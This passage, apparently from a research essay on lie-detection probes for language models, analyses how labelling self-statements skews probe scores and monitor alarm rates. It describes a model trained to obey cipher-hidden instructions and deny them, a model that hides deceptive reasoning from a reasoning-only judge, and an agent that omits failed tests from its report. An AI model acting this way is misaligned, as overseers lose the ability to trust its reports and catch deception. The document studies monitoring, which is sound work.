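Cooney and colleagues tried the same group's more varied training data on 31 models, and median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81. This counts against the idea that more varied pairs make a better general probe. It does not test matching, because they trained one probe for all the lies.

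Wang and colleagues describe an extreme case of a narrow detector. They found an internal feature in Claude Haiku 3.5 for correct multiple-choice answers, and a detector built on it was perfectly accurate on the questions with a hint of harm. The detector works because a lie in that setting is always a wrong option, so it would be useless on a sentence like "I only want to help".

To match a probe to natural deception, an auditor has to guess its type. Running all 16 probes avoids the guess but adds false alarms. If each one flags 1% of honest replies independently of the others, the chance that at least one flags a given honest reply is

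1 − 0.99¹⁶ = 14.9%

The real figure would be lower because many of the probes give similar scores, but it could still be several times the 1% the auditor intended.

### One denial under each treatment

An example from Wang and colleagues shows how labels for self-statements could matter on a real transcript. They trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to follow hidden instructions written in a simple cipher and to deny doing so. When someone asks what the hidden instruction says, the model replies that it isn't aware of one. It then says it is Claude, made by Anthropic to be "helpful, harmless, and honest", and offers to help. The false claim takes up 11 of the reply's 51 words.

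Most probes average over the whole reply, so the stock phrases would dominate the score. In the two-number example from earlier sections, an honest reply in the assistant register is at (1, 5) and a lie in that register is at (3, 5). If a fifth of a reply is a lie and the rest is honest self-description, the average is (1.4, 5).

| Reply | Trained without self-statements | Self-statements labelled honest | Self-statements labelled lies |
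|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary honest answer | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Ordinary lie | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Honest self-description | 2 | −3 | 6.5 |
| Self-description with one false sentence | 2.8 | −2.2 | 7.1 |

A probe trained with self-statements labeled honest scores the reply containing the lie below an ordinary honest answer, so it misses the lie. A probe trained with self-statements labeled as lies scores that reply above an ordinary lie, but it does the same to a completely honest self-description. Either way, the false sentence adds less than a point to the score, because averaging over the whole reply dilutes it. Scoring each sentence separately would reduce the dilution but would not remove the shift that the labels cause.

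The first column shows only one possible result of leaving self-statements out. The other two directions in the earlier exclusion example, (2, 1) and (2, −1), would give this reply scores of 7.8 and −2.2. A test without self-statements would not show which of these scores to expect.

A probe with a third class would probably assign the reply to that class. The three-class probe from the earlier example scores it 18.6 for the third class and −7.2 for a lie, almost the same as an honest self-description, which scores 19 and −8. The lie would then not be counted among the deceptive replies.

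With consistency labels, the result depends on what is compared. Suppose a model obeys a hidden instruction but denies having it, however it is asked. Comparing its answers with each other labels the denial honest because its answers agree, while comparing the denial with its behaviour labels it a lie. On real transcripts, a probe trained on changed answers may mostly flag conversations where the context changed. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that their own detectors learned to identify such changes.

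Experiments support parts of these predictions, but none has followed a treatment all the way from the labels for uncheckable self-statements to natural deception.

| Treatment | Likely report on real transcripts | What researchers have measured | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled honest | Misses lies told as routine self-description | In Jayabahu's game, probes trained where truth and the prescribed answer coincide often follow the prescribed answer | That trained disclaimers have the same effect |
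| Labelled lies | Flags ordinary disclaimers | A direction from role-play in which deceivers deny knowledge flagged 95% of honest denials | That denials of feelings behave like denials of knowledge |
| Left out | Gives scores with unknown error rates | Kaiser and Enderby's two classifiers, trained on the same questions, disagreed about sentience when told to say yes | How often, and in which direction, a probe errs |
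| Third label | Moves some lies out of the count | sAwMIL separates statements about invented places from true and false ones | That a class of self-statements becomes a topic detector |
| Consistency label | Flags changes of context | GPT-5 overturned about a quarter of the original labels in Hopkins and colleagues' data | That the same errors dominate in unstaged conversations |

### Reading activations during an audit

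Developers already use evidence from a new model's internals when they examine it. Wang and colleagues write that probes and steering have been useful in audits of frontier models, although they dropped linear truth probes from their own study after poor early results.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview appears to include a related method. Akulakov's *Claude Mythos Preview Hides Its Reasoning* reports that Anthropic ran activation verbalizers, tools that put a model's activations into words, on thousands of training transcripts and on behavioural evaluations. In roughly 29% of the test sessions, the activations indicated that the model had recognised a test without mentioning it. The commentary also describes a case in which the model reasoned about deception internally and carried it out while its written reasoning showed no sign of it, so a judge that reads only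 the reasoning would have missed the deception.

A verbalizer produces a description rather than an honest-or-lie score, so it needs no deception labels. Someone still has to decide whether a description that mentions deception is evidence of a lie, because the conversation may only be about deception. Features with deception labels can also be unreliable evidence of lying. In the party game that DeLeeuw and colleagues studied, they were often inactive while a model lied.

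An auditor whose detector raises many alarms will probably ask another language model to sort them. An EleutherAI experiment suggests how well such a judge would do on self-statements. The group took 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired each with the same reply, in which the model says it doesn't know. Because the replies were identical, they couldn't reveal which were lies, yet three judges reached AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76.

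The judges seem to have used their own knowledge as a guide to what Gemma knew. Whether one judge knew the answer to a question predicted the label with an AUROC of about 0.82. Among questions where that judge's knowledge was the same, it separated the labels no better than chance. The judges were also at chance on denials about the model itself, which have no outside answer to look up. A judge asked about "I have no feelings" would have no outside answer either, and it might just rely on the denial it learned in its own training.

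Natural deception can also occur without a lie. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) challenges the assumption that deceiving and lying are the same thing. EleutherAI expects deception in long tasks to take the form of omissions and distorted reports, which may contain no clearly false claim. For example, an agent might truthfully say it ran the tests but leave out that most of them failed. Any method that labels each sentence by whether the model believes it would count that report as honest.

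### How common self-statements fill the list of alarms

Benchmarks usually contain many lies, often as many as honest answers. Lies are presumably much rarer in everyday use, so a detector's small bias toward flagging a common kind of honest reply can cause most of its alarms.

Suppose a monitor reads 100,000 replies a day, of which 100 are lies. Another 20,000 contain an uncheckable self-statement, and we assume for now that all of these are honest. The probe catches 31% of the lies, the figure worked out above for the best of Cooney and colleagues' three detectors, and flags 1% of ordinary honest replies. The table compares a probe that also flags 1% of the replies with self-statements to one that flags 5% of them.

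| Replies | Number | Alarms without the bias | Alarms with the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 100 | 31 | 31 |
| Replies with a self-statement | 20,000 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Other honest replies | 79,900 | 799 | 799 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,030 | 1,830 |

With the bias, self-statements cause 55% of the alarms, and the share of alarms caused by real lies falls from 3.0% to 1.7%. A flag rate of 5% is not extreme. The prompted classifiers that Wang and colleagues tested flagged around 5% of ordinary replies in most settings, though some of those replies contained inaccuracies.

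The bias would be hard to see in a benchmark. If the scores in each group are normally distributed with the same spread, a shift of only 0.68 standard deviations raises the flag rate from 1% to 5%. In a test where a fifth of the honest answers are self-statements, that shift would lower the AUROC from about 0.90 to 0.88.

In general, if a share e of honest replies contain self-statements, these cause more alarms than all other honest replies when

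flag rate on self-statements / flag rate on other honest replies > (1 − e) / e

The probe has to flag self-statements more than four times as often if e is 20%, but one and a half times as often is enough if e is 40%.

A shift of the same size in the other direction, which "honest" labels might cause, would cut the alarms on the 20,000 self-statements from 200 to about 26. The monitor would appear better to its operator, but if lies phrased as self-description shifted equally, the probe would catch only 12% of them instead of 31%.

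So far the example has assumed that every self-statement is honest, which nobody can establish. An auditor who reviews the 1,830 alarms therefore has to choose a treatment again, this time for the hits. The next table shows how many lies the auditor would report under each treatment. For the consistency rule, it assumes that the model's self-statements never change and uses the invented error rates from the section on consistency labels, where the rule marks 60% of lies and 10% of honest answers as lies.

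| Treatment of the flagged self-statements | Reported lies | Alarms counted | Reported share of lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled honest | 31 | 1,830 | 1.7% |
| Labelled lies | 1,031 | 1,830 | 56% |
| Left out | 31 | 830 | 3.7% |
| Third label | 31, plus 1,000 undetermined | 830 | 3.7% |
| Consistency label | 99 | 1,830 | 5.4% |

The same alarms could therefore be reported as 31 lies a day or as more than a thousand. The consistency rule's count of 99 is also misleading, because 80 of those replies would be honest answers that changed for reasons other than deception.
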